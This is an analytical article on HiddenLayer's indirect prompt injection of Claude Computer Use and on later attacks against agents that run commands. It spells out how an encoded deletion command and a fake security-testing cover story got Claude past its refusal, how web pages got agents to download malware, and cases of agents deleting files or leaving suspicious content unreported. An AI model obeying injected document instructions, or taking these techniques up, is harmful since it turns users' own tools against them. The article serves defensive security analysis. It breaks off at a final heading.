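# HiddenLayer's Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use

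## Computer Use at its release and what Anthropic warned of

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems, published *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) on 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the Computer Use feature for its large language model, Claude. HiddenLayer showed that instructions hidden in a PDF could make Claude delete every file on the Linux system it was operating.

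Anthropic released Computer Use as a public beta on 22 October 2024. The release included an upgraded version of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an interface through which developers could have that model operate a computer, and a reference implementation, a working example for developers to run or adapt. Earlier language models had mostly acted through special-purpose tools that developers wrote for them. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic proposed to teach Claude general computer skills so it could use software designed for people. The company called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

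*Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude looks at a screenshot and counts how many pixels the cursor must move, horizontally or vertically, to reach the right spot. Anthropic trained it on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during training. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers expected, but the results were still modest. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical report on the new models, gives a success rate of 14.9% within 15 steps and 22% within 50, against about 72% for people. Those scores offer little reassurance, because they measure how well Claude navigates using screenshots, and the reference implementation also let it send typed commands straight to the operating system.

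### The agent loop

Willison (2024) noted on the day of release, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, that Anthropic did not supply the computer. The developer sends Claude text and screenshots, and Claude sends back what to do next. The reference implementation provides a computer in the form of a container, an isolated software environment that limits what a program inside it can reach on the host computer. A single command starts the container with Ubuntu Linux and a set of ordinary programs, and opens a web page where the user types requests next to a live view of the desktop.

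Tools of this kind turn a language model into an agent that takes actions and uses the results to choose what to do next. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use*, explains this cycle with the harmless task of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop.

1. The developer's program sends Claude the user's request, along with a description of each available tool.
2. Claude replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its input. For the cat picture, the natural first request is a screenshot.
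3. The program reads the request, carries it out in the container and returns the result to Claude in a new message. Here the result is an image of the desktop.
4. Claude picks the next action on the basis of that result, perhaps a click on the browser icon, then a search for cats, then a command to save the file. The program carries out each of these in the same way. Once Claude replies in plain text and requests no tool, the program stops.

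The cycle of carrying out a request and choosing the next one can repeat dozens of times without user input. Anthropic calls this the agent loop.

Durner's *Anthropic Computer Use* describes the three tools that the reference implementation gives Claude. One takes screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. Another is a small text editor for viewing and changing files. The third is a shell, which runs typed commands directly on the operating system. The shell is by far the most powerful, since a single line can install a program or delete a whole directory. Willison used the demo on its first day to compile small programs and install video software.

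Durner also reprints the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program sends to Claude with every request. One instruction says that if Claude needs to read a whole PDF and not just the page on the screen, it should download the file, convert it to plain text and read that text in the editor. This is sensible advice, since Claude would otherwise have to scroll through many screenshots, but it also means that all of the document's text reaches the model, including anything a person looking at the page would overlook.

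Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Claude emits a request, and for the shell, the editor and the desktop, the developer's code executes it. The natural place for a check is between the request and its execution, but the original demo had none there. In the code reprinted in *Claude Computer Use Demo*, a Japanese walk-through of the loop, the program runs each tool as soon as Claude asks for it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, without ever asking a person for approval.

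### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a model makes it depart from the instructions it should follow. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text, usually to bypass a content restriction or extract the application's confidential instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if someone other than the user wrote the text. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was always the user.

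Twenty months before Computer Use was released, Greshake and colleagues published a description of an attack they named indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and a model reads them while doing a task for someone else, who becomes the victim. Greshake and colleagues made such attacks work against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4. When a user opened the assistant beside a web page, invisible text on the page could steer the model. They noted that attackers could encode their instructions to get past filters, and they expected the danger to grow as models acted with more autonomy and less oversight.

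*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more everyday example. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV for the model to approve it, and the model does.

Part of the reason is how a document reaches the model. In Claude's developer interface, each message in a conversation has one of two roles, "user" or "assistant". Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that a tool's output goes back in a message with the role "user", so the text of a PDF arrives in the same stream as the user's request. The program does mark the text as a tool result, and some other companies' interfaces give tool output a role of its own, but such labels are only hints to the model. According to David C, a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and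 instructions; it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training can make a model give more weight to the user's words than to a document's, but it does not strictly separate the two.

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection to a flaw in the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so people could operate the switches by whistling. Starting in the 1980s, phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier also groups prompt injection with SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for a name or an address.

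David C accepts the resemblance but considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. A database can keep commands and values strictly separate, but nobody has found a way to do this inside a language model, and David C thinks nobody may ever find one. David C considers the confused deputy a better model. This is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. For Computer Use, this model seems more useful because it focuses on the privileges rather than the hostile text. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For an agent with a shell, that means anything the shell's account has permission to do.

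### The warnings and their limits

Anthropic told developers about the problem on the first day. Willison found a large red "Caution" box in the documentation and in the introductory file of the reference implementation. The Japanese technology company Classmethod reprinted the box in full in *Claude Computer Useの開発における注意点をドキュメントから読み解く* (2024) on 23 October, the day before HiddenLayer published. Anthropic warned in the box that in some circumstances Claude "will follow commands found in content" even when these conflict with the user's instructions. This describes indirect prompt injection exactly, although the examples given are web pages and images, not PDFs.

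Along with the warning, Anthropic recommended four precautions to developers. They should run Computer Use in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, to prevent accidents and direct attacks on the system. They should keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from the model so that nobody can steal it through the model. They should restrict internet access to a list of permitted domains, to reduce the model's exposure to malicious content. They should have a human confirm any decision with meaningful real-world consequences and any step that requires consent, such as making a payment or accepting terms of service. Anthropic also asked developers to inform their users of the risks and obtain their agreement.

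Most of this advice rests on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person. Isolating the model and withholding data from it limit the damage when that happens. A list of permitted domains makes Claude less likely to encounter hostile text online, but doesn't protect against hostile text in a file already on the machine. Only human confirmation would stop a particular harmful action, and developers had to build that themselves because the demo's loop did not include it.

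The demo also did not follow all the other advice by default. Classmethod observed that its container provided the recommended isolation, but that connecting important files to it would expose them, and that developers had to limit internet access separately. The system prompt stated that Claude had internet access and was free to install software. The demo did display a warning to users that malicious web content could hijack Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, still lists the four precautions. It also describes classifiers the company added later, which are separate models that scan content for suspected injections.

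The *Model Card Addendum* describes the threat more narrowly. Anthropic reports that it built internal test sets of prompt injection attacks, trained both new models on adversarial interactions and improved their ability to recognise and resist such attempts. The addendum gives no attack success rate, so readers could not tell whether Claude resisted most attacks or only a few more than before. It defines prompt injection as an attack in which "a malicious user feeds instructions to a model", and describes the improvement as better recognition of adversarial prompts "from a user". Both phrases describe direct prompt injection. Nothing in the addendum indicates that the training also included hostile documents, though it may well have. The only hint of indirect injection is a one-sentence version of the four precautions, which Anthropic recommends for Computer Use in particular.

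In the rest of the addendum's safety section, Anthropic also treats the user as the attacker. Its staff tested whether people could abuse Computer Use to create accounts or distribute content at scale, evade age checks, or fill in forms abusively, and judged none of these risks imminent. For cybersecurity, they assessed whether the feature would help a novice run attack scripts. The classifiers Anthropic announced at the release, meant to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring, appear to have been aimed at malicious users too. Misuse is a reasonable concern when releasing a tool like this, but testing for it does not show what happens when an honest user opens a malicious file.

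### The case for releasing it early

Anthropic released Computer Use without claiming to have solved prompt injection. In *Developing a computer use model*, the company reasoned that the feature mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, and adds little to the skills themselves. Because the ability to operate a computer could worsen any catastrophic risks that future models might pose, Anthropic thought it was probably better to introduce the feature while models still needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards, and to start working on its safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

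AI Safety Level 2 is the baseline set of protections in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It applies to models that cannot yet, for example, significantly help someone with basic technical training build a biological or nuclear weapon.

There are good reasons to release computer use while the model is still slow and error-prone. Some weaknesses only come to light when outsiders attack a system, and it is safer to find them before the model becomes highly capable. But the safety level offers limited assurance. It measures how close a model is to enabling a catastrophe, and its deployment rules aim to reduce misuse. A model far below every threshold in the policy can still wipe a disk because it followed an instruction in a document. In October 2024, protection against harm on that scale consisted of whatever resistance Claude had gained from training and whatever precautions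 the developer chose to take.

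## The demonstration of 24 October 2024: from a PDF to a deleted file system

Martin demonstrated the attack with the container that Anthropic supplied for trying out Computer Use. The user was setting up a HiddenLayer environment and asked Claude to open a PDF of instructions in their home directory and do the set-up for them. In Martin's scenario, an attacker had added their own instructions to the PDF before the user downloaded it, including one to delete every file on the system.

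The user had asked Claude to do what the document said, which makes this a harder case than a hidden instruction in a job applicant's CV. A recruiter's assistant can safely ignore any instructions it finds in a CV. Claude could not have done its task if it had ignored every instruction in the PDF, so it had to distinguish the steps the user wanted from one that no user would want.

### The two attempts

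In the first attempt, the PDF contained the deletion command without any disguise. Claude extracted the text, recognised the command as dangerous and stopped. Anthropic had trained the model to resist injections, which may explain the refusal, but the command is also among the most destructive in Linux, and a model without that training might have refused it too.

Martin says Claude refused because it recognised that the document contained a potentially dangerous instruction and judged that it should not carry out such instructions. Martin then altered the PDF to defeat both judgements, but left the user's request unchanged.

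Martin encoded the command, as malware authors often do to hide their code, and added directions for decoding it. The dangerous words no longer appeared in the text, so Claude could not recognise them by reading it. According to Martin, Claude was still hesitant to run an obfuscated command, which was reasonable, since people rarely hide harmless ones.

Martin dealt with that hesitation by adding a cover story that described the machine as a virtual environment for security testing, where it was acceptable to run potentially dangerous commands. Security testers do run destructive commands on purpose, and wiping a machine that exists only for testing harms nobody, so if the story were true, the command's danger would be no reason to refuse it.

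Given the same request and the altered PDF, Claude found the file, extracted the text and ran the command in the shell. Martin's video shows Claude deleting the entire file system.

The cover story was also close to the truth, since Claude was working in an isolated environment that a security company was using for a test. The demo's standard system prompt, which Durner reprints, tells Claude that it is using an Ubuntu virtual machine, so the developer's description agreed with part of the attacker's story. It's unclear how much this mattered. On someone's everyday computer, full of personal files, Claude would have had some evidence against the story.

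Martin's explanation fits these results, but they do not fully test it, because Martin gives no result for a plain command accompanied by the cover story. If Claude had run that too, the disguise would have been unnecessary, and the main weakness would have been that Claude readily accepted a document's claims about the environment Claude was running in.

The injected instruction's resemblance to the task probably also helped. *Exploiting Computer Control Agents (CCAs)*, an unsigned report misdated February 2024, describes more than 100 attack scenarios against Computer Use. It reports that the agent readily followed instructions in local files, and that injections worked better when they fitted the user's request, especially for technical jobs such as installing or debugging software. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to process a folder of dog pictures. One image was black, with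 text asking the agent to run a disguised destructive command, and the agent ran it. The report gives no success rates, but it notes that attacks often failed because the agent struggled with simple steps such as scrolling.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) tested other companies' models with a crude injection and with one that presented the same dangerous action as necessary for the user's task. With the second injection, the share of trials in which the model attempted the unauthorised action rose from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large, but fell from 24% to 4% for Latam-GPT, which was tested in Spanish.

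### The confused deputy

Martin classes the demonstration as a confused deputy attack. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

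The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that had given it the extra permission, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because the billing file was not the only sensitive one, more would appear later, and some customers might have good reason to write in that directory. He preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write the output using only that capability. Customers with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

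In Martin's demonstration, Claude was the deputy. The user and the developer had given it a shell on the machine, and it used that access to follow an instruction from the PDF's author, who had no rights there. The developer's program ran the command just as it would have run one that the user wanted.

Whether this counts as a confused deputy attack depends on the definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has, as when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. The user in Martin's demonstration was presumably entitled to delete files on the machine, so the attack falls outside that definition. It does fit the broader definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which covers any attack that uses injected content to make an agent exercise its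 legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes.

Authority should have been checked between Claude's request and its execution. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a check at every tool call should establish whose authority the call relies on and whether the content that prompted it is entitled to use that authority. They treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content uses the user's authority.

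Mellafe Zuvic similarly separates giving a model access to a tool from authorising a particular use of it. An audit of three popular toolkits for building agents found that all controlled which tools a model could access, but none by default checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. The Computer Use demo also lacked this check.

Such a check is easier to write for some tools than for others. Mellafe Zuvic's solution checks a payment's destination against a list of accounts that the operator has verified, and nothing the model reads can change that list. Shell commands have no comparable list, since the point of a shell is to run almost anything. A developer who tried to list the forbidden commands instead would face Hardy's problem with file names, and an attacker could also disguise the command.

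David C describes a simpler rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is close to Hardy's solution, and it would have stopped the attack, because Claude would have lost access to the shell when it opened the PDF. But it would also have blocked the user's task, since the user wanted Claude to act on the document's instructions. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so once it could specify which authority it was using, it could always choose the right one. Claude has no such separation between the user's wishes and the attacker's, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

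### Anthropic's four precautions against this attack

Martin did not test how Anthropic's recommended precautions would have changed the outcome, so their effect can only be inferred from how the attack worked.

A container or virtual machine with minimal privileges helps most. The container confined the loss in the demonstration, and a developer can replace a wrecked container with a single command. But the start command that Willison used on release day shares one folder from the developer's home directory with the container, and deleting everything Claude can reach would probably empty that folder too. The same applies to any other folder a developer shares for Claude to work on.

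Minimal privileges would have protected the system files, since an ordinary Linux account cannot delete them, though it can delete the user's own documents. Claude had more than minimal privileges in the demo, because it could install software, which normally requires administrator rights on Ubuntu. Anthropic's later guidance for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes rules outside the model that can block any command requesting those rights. A rule that looks for particular words could miss a disguised command, so removing the rights from the account is more reliable.

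Computer use does not always run in a container. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* points out that in Claude Cowork, a later Anthropic product, the agent normally runs commands in a virtual machine, but computer use operates on the user's actual desktop and applications.

Keeping sensitive data away from the model would have done little here. It limits what an attacker can steal, but deleting files doesn't require a password. Files that the developer keeps off the machine entirely will survive, but people tend to apply this precaution to login details and confidential records, not to other files they would miss, such as family photographs.

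A list of permitted domains would not have helped, because the user had already downloaded the PDF and deleting files needs no connection. Network limits are more useful against data theft. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of a malicious file containing instructions for an agent to send customer data to an outside server, a transfer that network controls can block.

Asking a person to confirm consequential actions could have stopped the deletion if the program had asked about this command and the person had refused, but both are uncertain when the command is disguised. If Claude decides which actions need confirmation, it may not ask about a command whose effect it doesn't recognise. If the program asks about every shell command, a long set-up job may produce dozens of requests, mostly for harmless steps, and the user may start approving them without reading. A user who does read the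 disguised command will see an unintelligible string, perhaps with an innocent explanation from Claude. It would be safest to refuse any command they can't read, but a user who hands over a set-up job because they don't understand it may be unable to read the legitimate commands either.

Anthropic's current documentation tells developers to place any human confirmation before each desktop action, because Claude can request several actions in one response and complete a multistep action within a single turn. Anthropic also advised developers in 2025 to review Claude's actions and logs, which helps them find out what went wrong but does not restore deleted files.

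Martin remarks that Anthropic's heavy warnings limit the usefulness of Computer Use. The set-up task is a good example, because setting up software usually requires permission to install it, a connection to download it and access to the machine where the user wants it. A developer who withholds all of these from the agent is much safer, but the agent cannot do the job.

### What one filmed success can establish

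The video shows one success, which establishes that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Martin gives no success rate and doesn't say how many versions of the PDF failed before one succeeded, or whether the successful version worked again. A repeat would have been informative because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

Even a low success rate could be dangerous, because an attacker can send the same file to many people. If a PDF worked one time in fifty and a thousand users gave it to their agents, about twenty would lose their files. The demonstration is compatible with a success rate of one in fifty or nine in ten, which would call for different judgements about Claude's training.

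Martin does not compare models or name the version of Claude used, although the demo ran the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by default. The post therefore does not show whether Anthropic's new training against injections had made the model any harder to attack than its predecessor, or whether a competitor's model would have done better. HiddenLayer has not added comparative figures to the post since 2024.

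The target was a disposable container with nothing of value in it. Martin demonstrated only deletion, but lists other harms an attacker might cause, such as stealing data, tampering with accounts and installing malicious software. Deletion makes for a dramatic video, but it earns an attacker nothing directly and the victim notices at once. A criminal would probably prefer a less noticeable attack, like the one by security researcher Johann Rehberger, who used a web page to get Computer Use to download and launch a program.

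HiddenLayer also had a commercial interest in the result. Martin ends by recommending that companies install a prompt monitoring system before deploying agents, and names HiddenLayer's product, AI Detection and Response, as one that can detect such injections. The post contains no test of the product against this PDF or any other. A company selling protection benefits from making an attack look easy, which is a reason to want to know how many attempts failed. This interest doesn't make the video less credible, and Martin did report the attempt that Claude refused.

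A detector could plausibly have caught this file, because an encoded string next to a claim that dangerous commands are acceptable is suspicious even if the software can't determine what the string does. But an attacker can rewrite the text, and David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. HiddenLayer later published an attack called EchoGram, in which a well-chosen sequence of tokens makes a defensive model approve harmful content. It works against two of the most common kinds of detector, text classifiers and language models used as judges.

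## Later attacks on agents that can run commands

In the same week as HiddenLayer's result, Johann Rehberger used a web page to take control of a machine running Computer Use. Over the next two years, researchers got similar results against newer Claude models and other companies' agents. Real attackers also began to try such attacks, though there is much less evidence that they have harmed anyone.

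### Rehberger's web pages

*ZombAIs*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a test of whether a web page could make Claude install malware. Rehberger used a server of the kind intruders use to control other people's computers, put a program online that would connect a machine to it, and sent Claude to a page containing instructions.

The page got Claude to run a shell command on the first try, but Claude balked at using one to download the program, objecting to untrusted addresses and to the usual download commands. Rehberger then replaced the instructions with one ordinary sentence asking the reader to download and open a file with a harmless-sounding name. Claude clicked the link in the browser. When it couldn't find the file in the expected folder, it searched for it, gave it permission to run and started it. The program connected to Rehberger's server and gave him remote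 control of the test machine.

Unlike HiddenLayer, Rehberger had no command to disguise. His page contained only a request, and the harmful code was in a program that Claude apparently did not inspect. A filter for destructive commands or encoded strings would have found nothing. A list of permitted domains would probably have blocked this attack, unlike HiddenLayer's.

Claude refused to run an unknown program that arrived through the shell but accepted one that arrived through the browser, although both are equally dangerous. Perhaps a download command in a shell looks more like a typical attack than clicking a link, which looks like ordinary browsing.

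In May 2025 Rehberger adapted ClickFix, a trick that criminals play on people. A web page claims that something is broken, or that visitors must prove they are human, and leads them to run a malicious command on their own computer. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* reports that nearly every variation also worked on Claude's computer use, then running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude rarely refused, and Rehberger suspected that it sometimes mistook the page for a CAPTCHA, a test to tell humans from machines, which it was trained to leave to the user. Once the page looked less like a CAPTCHA, the refusals almost disappeared.

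Claude entered the command in a terminal window on the desktop, not through the separate shell tool, so a check on the shell tool alone would have missed it. In another version, which also worked well, the page displayed the command openly and asked Claude to type it. Seven months after HiddenLayer's demonstration, a newer model would run an undisguised command from a stranger's web page, although this one fetched a script and was not openly destructive. Rehberger gives no success rate for any of these attacks.

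Other companies' agents had similar faults. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a series of them that Rehberger published in August 2025. An attacker could trick the coding agent Amp into changing its own settings to allow new shell commands. Its developers fixed this fault. Another coding agent, Devin, had no protection against injections that made it run commands.

### How MITRE records the HiddenLayer case

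MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2026). *ATLAS* lists HiddenLayer's demonstration as case AML.CS0046 and dates it 24 October 2024, though MITRE only added the entry on 30 January 2026. It classifies the case as an exercise, carried out by researchers, rather than an incident, which involves a real attacker.

MITRE divides the attack into seven steps. The last is *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which MITRE defines as using an agent's tools to destroy data. MITRE also notes that the PDF could have reached a real user by email or through a shared document store.

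The entry classifies the attack but reports no new test of it. Its only reference is HiddenLayer's post, so it is not independent evidence that the attack works. It also refers to the deletion of "the victim's filesystem", which could make readers think someone lost their files.

MITRE also lists Rehberger's ClickFix demonstration as an exercise, and notes that the script only opened the calculator. In another exercise, from June 2025, Backslash Security attacked the code editor Cursor with an encoded command. Cursor asked the user for approval before running shell commands, and the encoding made it harder for the user to see that this one was malicious.

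### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive prompt into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that people were already using. Amazon Web Services (AWS) distributes it as an extension to a popular code editor. On 13 July the attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to the extension's public repository. Four days later AWS included that code in version 1.84.0. According to MITRE, the code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent, let it use every tool without asking, and have it delete the user's files and cloud resources.

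The malicious code failed to run. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (bulletin AWS-2025-015, 2025) attributes the failure to a syntax error and reports that the code changed no services or customer environments. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and released a clean one. It still told customers to remove the old version, because the code remained in existing installations.

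MITRE's summary agrees with AWS, but its list of steps describes the agent as having deleted resources. That list probably records what the attacker intended. AWS has an interest in reporting no damage, but it attributes the lack of damage to a specific mistake by the attacker, and MITRE names nobody who lost data.

The Amazon Q case was a supply chain attack, in which someone tampers with software before its users receive it. HiddenLayer's attack depended on a user giving Claude a hostile document, whereas the Amazon Q extension would have started the agent and given it instructions regardless of what the user was doing. MITRE classes the Amazon Q prompt as a direct injection and HiddenLayer's as an indirect one.

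Training a model to distrust documents would do little against a prompt that arrives through the same channel as legitimate instructions. An attacker who can add code to a product can also write code that deletes files without an agent. Tighter control of credentials and a proper review of each release would address the cause.

Amazon Q was also vulnerable to indirect injection, as Rehberger reported separately. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) that certain commands could run without human confirmation when a user with an open chat session accessed a malicious file. Invisible characters could sometimes obscure those commands.

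### Demonstrations in 2026

In February 2026, HiddenLayer described an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a web page made the assistant run a script. The script left instructions for OpenClaw to check the attacker's server for new orders every half-hour. By default, OpenClaw ran commands without the user's approval and outside any sandbox.

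The user in this demonstration had asked only for a summary of the page, so OpenClaw did not need to follow any instructions in it, whereas Claude needed to follow instructions in the set-up PDF. The attack also lasted longer than a deletion because the attacker's instructions became part of the system prompt in later sessions.

In mid-2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that opposes the hurried use of AI in cyber defence, attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It asked them to review the security of a software library, and documentation planted in the library led both to run a hostile program without asking the user. Both agents were in modes where a classifier decides which commands need a person's approval.

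The institute designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same attack also worked on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. As with Rehberger's first web page, the text contained no obviously dangerous command, and running a security check suited the task. The institute repeated the attack many times but gives no success rate. The version it published is harmless.

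Such results had become common by then. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

### Exercises and incidents with victims

In May 2026, Johannes Link, who maintains the Java testing library jqwik and opposes AI coding agents, released a version whose output included a line meant to make agents delete tests and code. The line was hidden from people watching a terminal but visible to agents reading the raw output. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) describes one documented case in which Claude Code flagged the instruction and refused to follow it. Snyk judged the impact limited, and Link soon replaced the line with a milder one.

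This is the closest real case to HiddenLayer's PDF, because an agent doing ordinary work read an instruction to destroy the user's files. Link had hidden the line from people but not from the model, so it resembled HiddenLayer's undisguised first attempt, which Claude also refused. The AI Now Institute notes that other agents did not stop the instruction, but does not report any losses.

An incident with victims had already occurred in February, involving Cline, an open-source coding tool. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers had assigned Claude to sort bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could submit. The title of each report went straight into Claude's prompt, and a misconfiguration gave Claude excessive permissions (The Hacker News, 2026). *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) showed on a copy of the project that a title could make Claude run commands, which worked in every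 attempt. It also explained how an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline fixed it only after the researcher made it public on 9 February. Cline then tried to revoke the exposed credentials and deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an unknown person used the one that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines.

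That version remained available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, though this is not an exact count of machines or people. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists Cline's users among those harmed. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked. As far as anyone knows, the harm was unwanted software with broad access to people's computers.

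The intruder probably got in through prompt injection, but nobody has proved it. adnanthekhan found signs of tampering in Cline's release process from 31 January, before the flaw was public, and considered the bug-sorting agent the most obvious route.

Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described malware found on a customer's machine, where a website had planted a file of instructions for coding agents in the Downloads folder. The company, which sells security products, calls this an attempted attack. Its account is better evidence that someone tried the method than that it caused harm.

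MITRE's labels only roughly indicate whether anyone was harmed. It labels the Amazon Q case an incident, although AWS found no damage. It labels another case an exercise, although it involved strangers. In January 2026, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, and 16 users ran it within eight hours. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them, but MITRE notes that the add-on could have delivered malware.

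In a February 2026 review of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) rated data theft through an agent's tools as "Realized", its term for techniques seen in real attacks, and data destruction through them as "Demonstrated". There still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an indirect prompt injection destroying a victim's files. Attackers may prefer theft, and some cases could have gone unrecognised because wiping a machine may destroy the document and logs that would explain what happened.

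However, agents have also destroyed files without an attacker. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletions to junctions, a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of harm by AI agents with no attacker involved. These accidents are not evidence about prompt injection, but limiting what an agent can delete would reduce the damage from both.

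## How well Claude has resisted such attacks since 2025

When Martin filmed Claude deleting a file system, Anthropic had published no figure for how often Claude followed injected instructions. By late 2025 it was publishing attack success rates with its major models, and those rates have since fallen sharply. They are easy to misread because they can vary widely between versions of the same test. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0% on one version and, within three months, 78.6% on another.

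### Training, classifiers and the present documentation

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude against injections. In a November 2025 post on browser agents, Anthropic said it plants malicious instructions in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound authoritative or urgent. This is explicitly training against indirect injection, which the 2024 addendum did not mention.

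Anthropic's defenses against prompt injection may have had a side effect. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, describes two isolated cases in which earlier versions left something out of their answers during simulated tests. In one, the model found a fictional note about how to smuggle out a model's weights and didn't mention it. Anthropic thinks these defenses best explain both cases. A model that has learned to disregard suspicious text may also fail to report it, even when users would want to know, such as after giving their agent a poisoned PDF.

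The other main defence is a set of classifiers that scan what the tools return, such as screenshots. In its documentation as of September 2025, Anthropic told developers that when a classifier flagged a screenshot, it would steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation before the next action. By October 2026, Anthropic said the classifier instead steers Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user before acting on it. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn this off, for instance if nobody is watching the agent.

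That check suits web page instructions that are unrelated to the task. It might help less with HiddenLayer's PDF, because Claude could reasonably conclude that the user had approved the document's instructions. Claude also read the PDF's text through the shell, so a classifier that scanned only screenshots would have missed it.

Computer Use has left beta on Anthropic's own interface and on Google Cloud, but remains in beta on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms. Anthropic has kept the warning and the four precautions from 2024 almost word for word, and adds that the precautions "remain important even with these classifiers in place".

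### How the tests work

In each scenario of such a test, the agent has an ordinary task, and an attacker places an instruction where the agent will read it. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Anthropic tests Claude's resistance to prompt injection in computer use and coding with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights to improve its attacks, and it gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Replaying a fixed collection of known attacks would be simpler, but Anthropic considers this a common pitfall because a model can learn to resist familiar attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

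The success rate can be measured as the share of all attempts that succeeded or as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second rate is almost always much higher. Anthropic also reports most results with and without its additional safeguards, which shows how much of the resistance comes from the model itself.

Anthropic argues that these conditions favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This is fair for an attacker who has to practise on the victim. But anyone can rent the same model and test attacks in private, as Martin presumably did, and many people run Claude in standard products whose set-up is publicly known. An attacker could therefore make 200 attempts unseen and send out only the one that worked.

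### Opus 4.6 and repeated attempts

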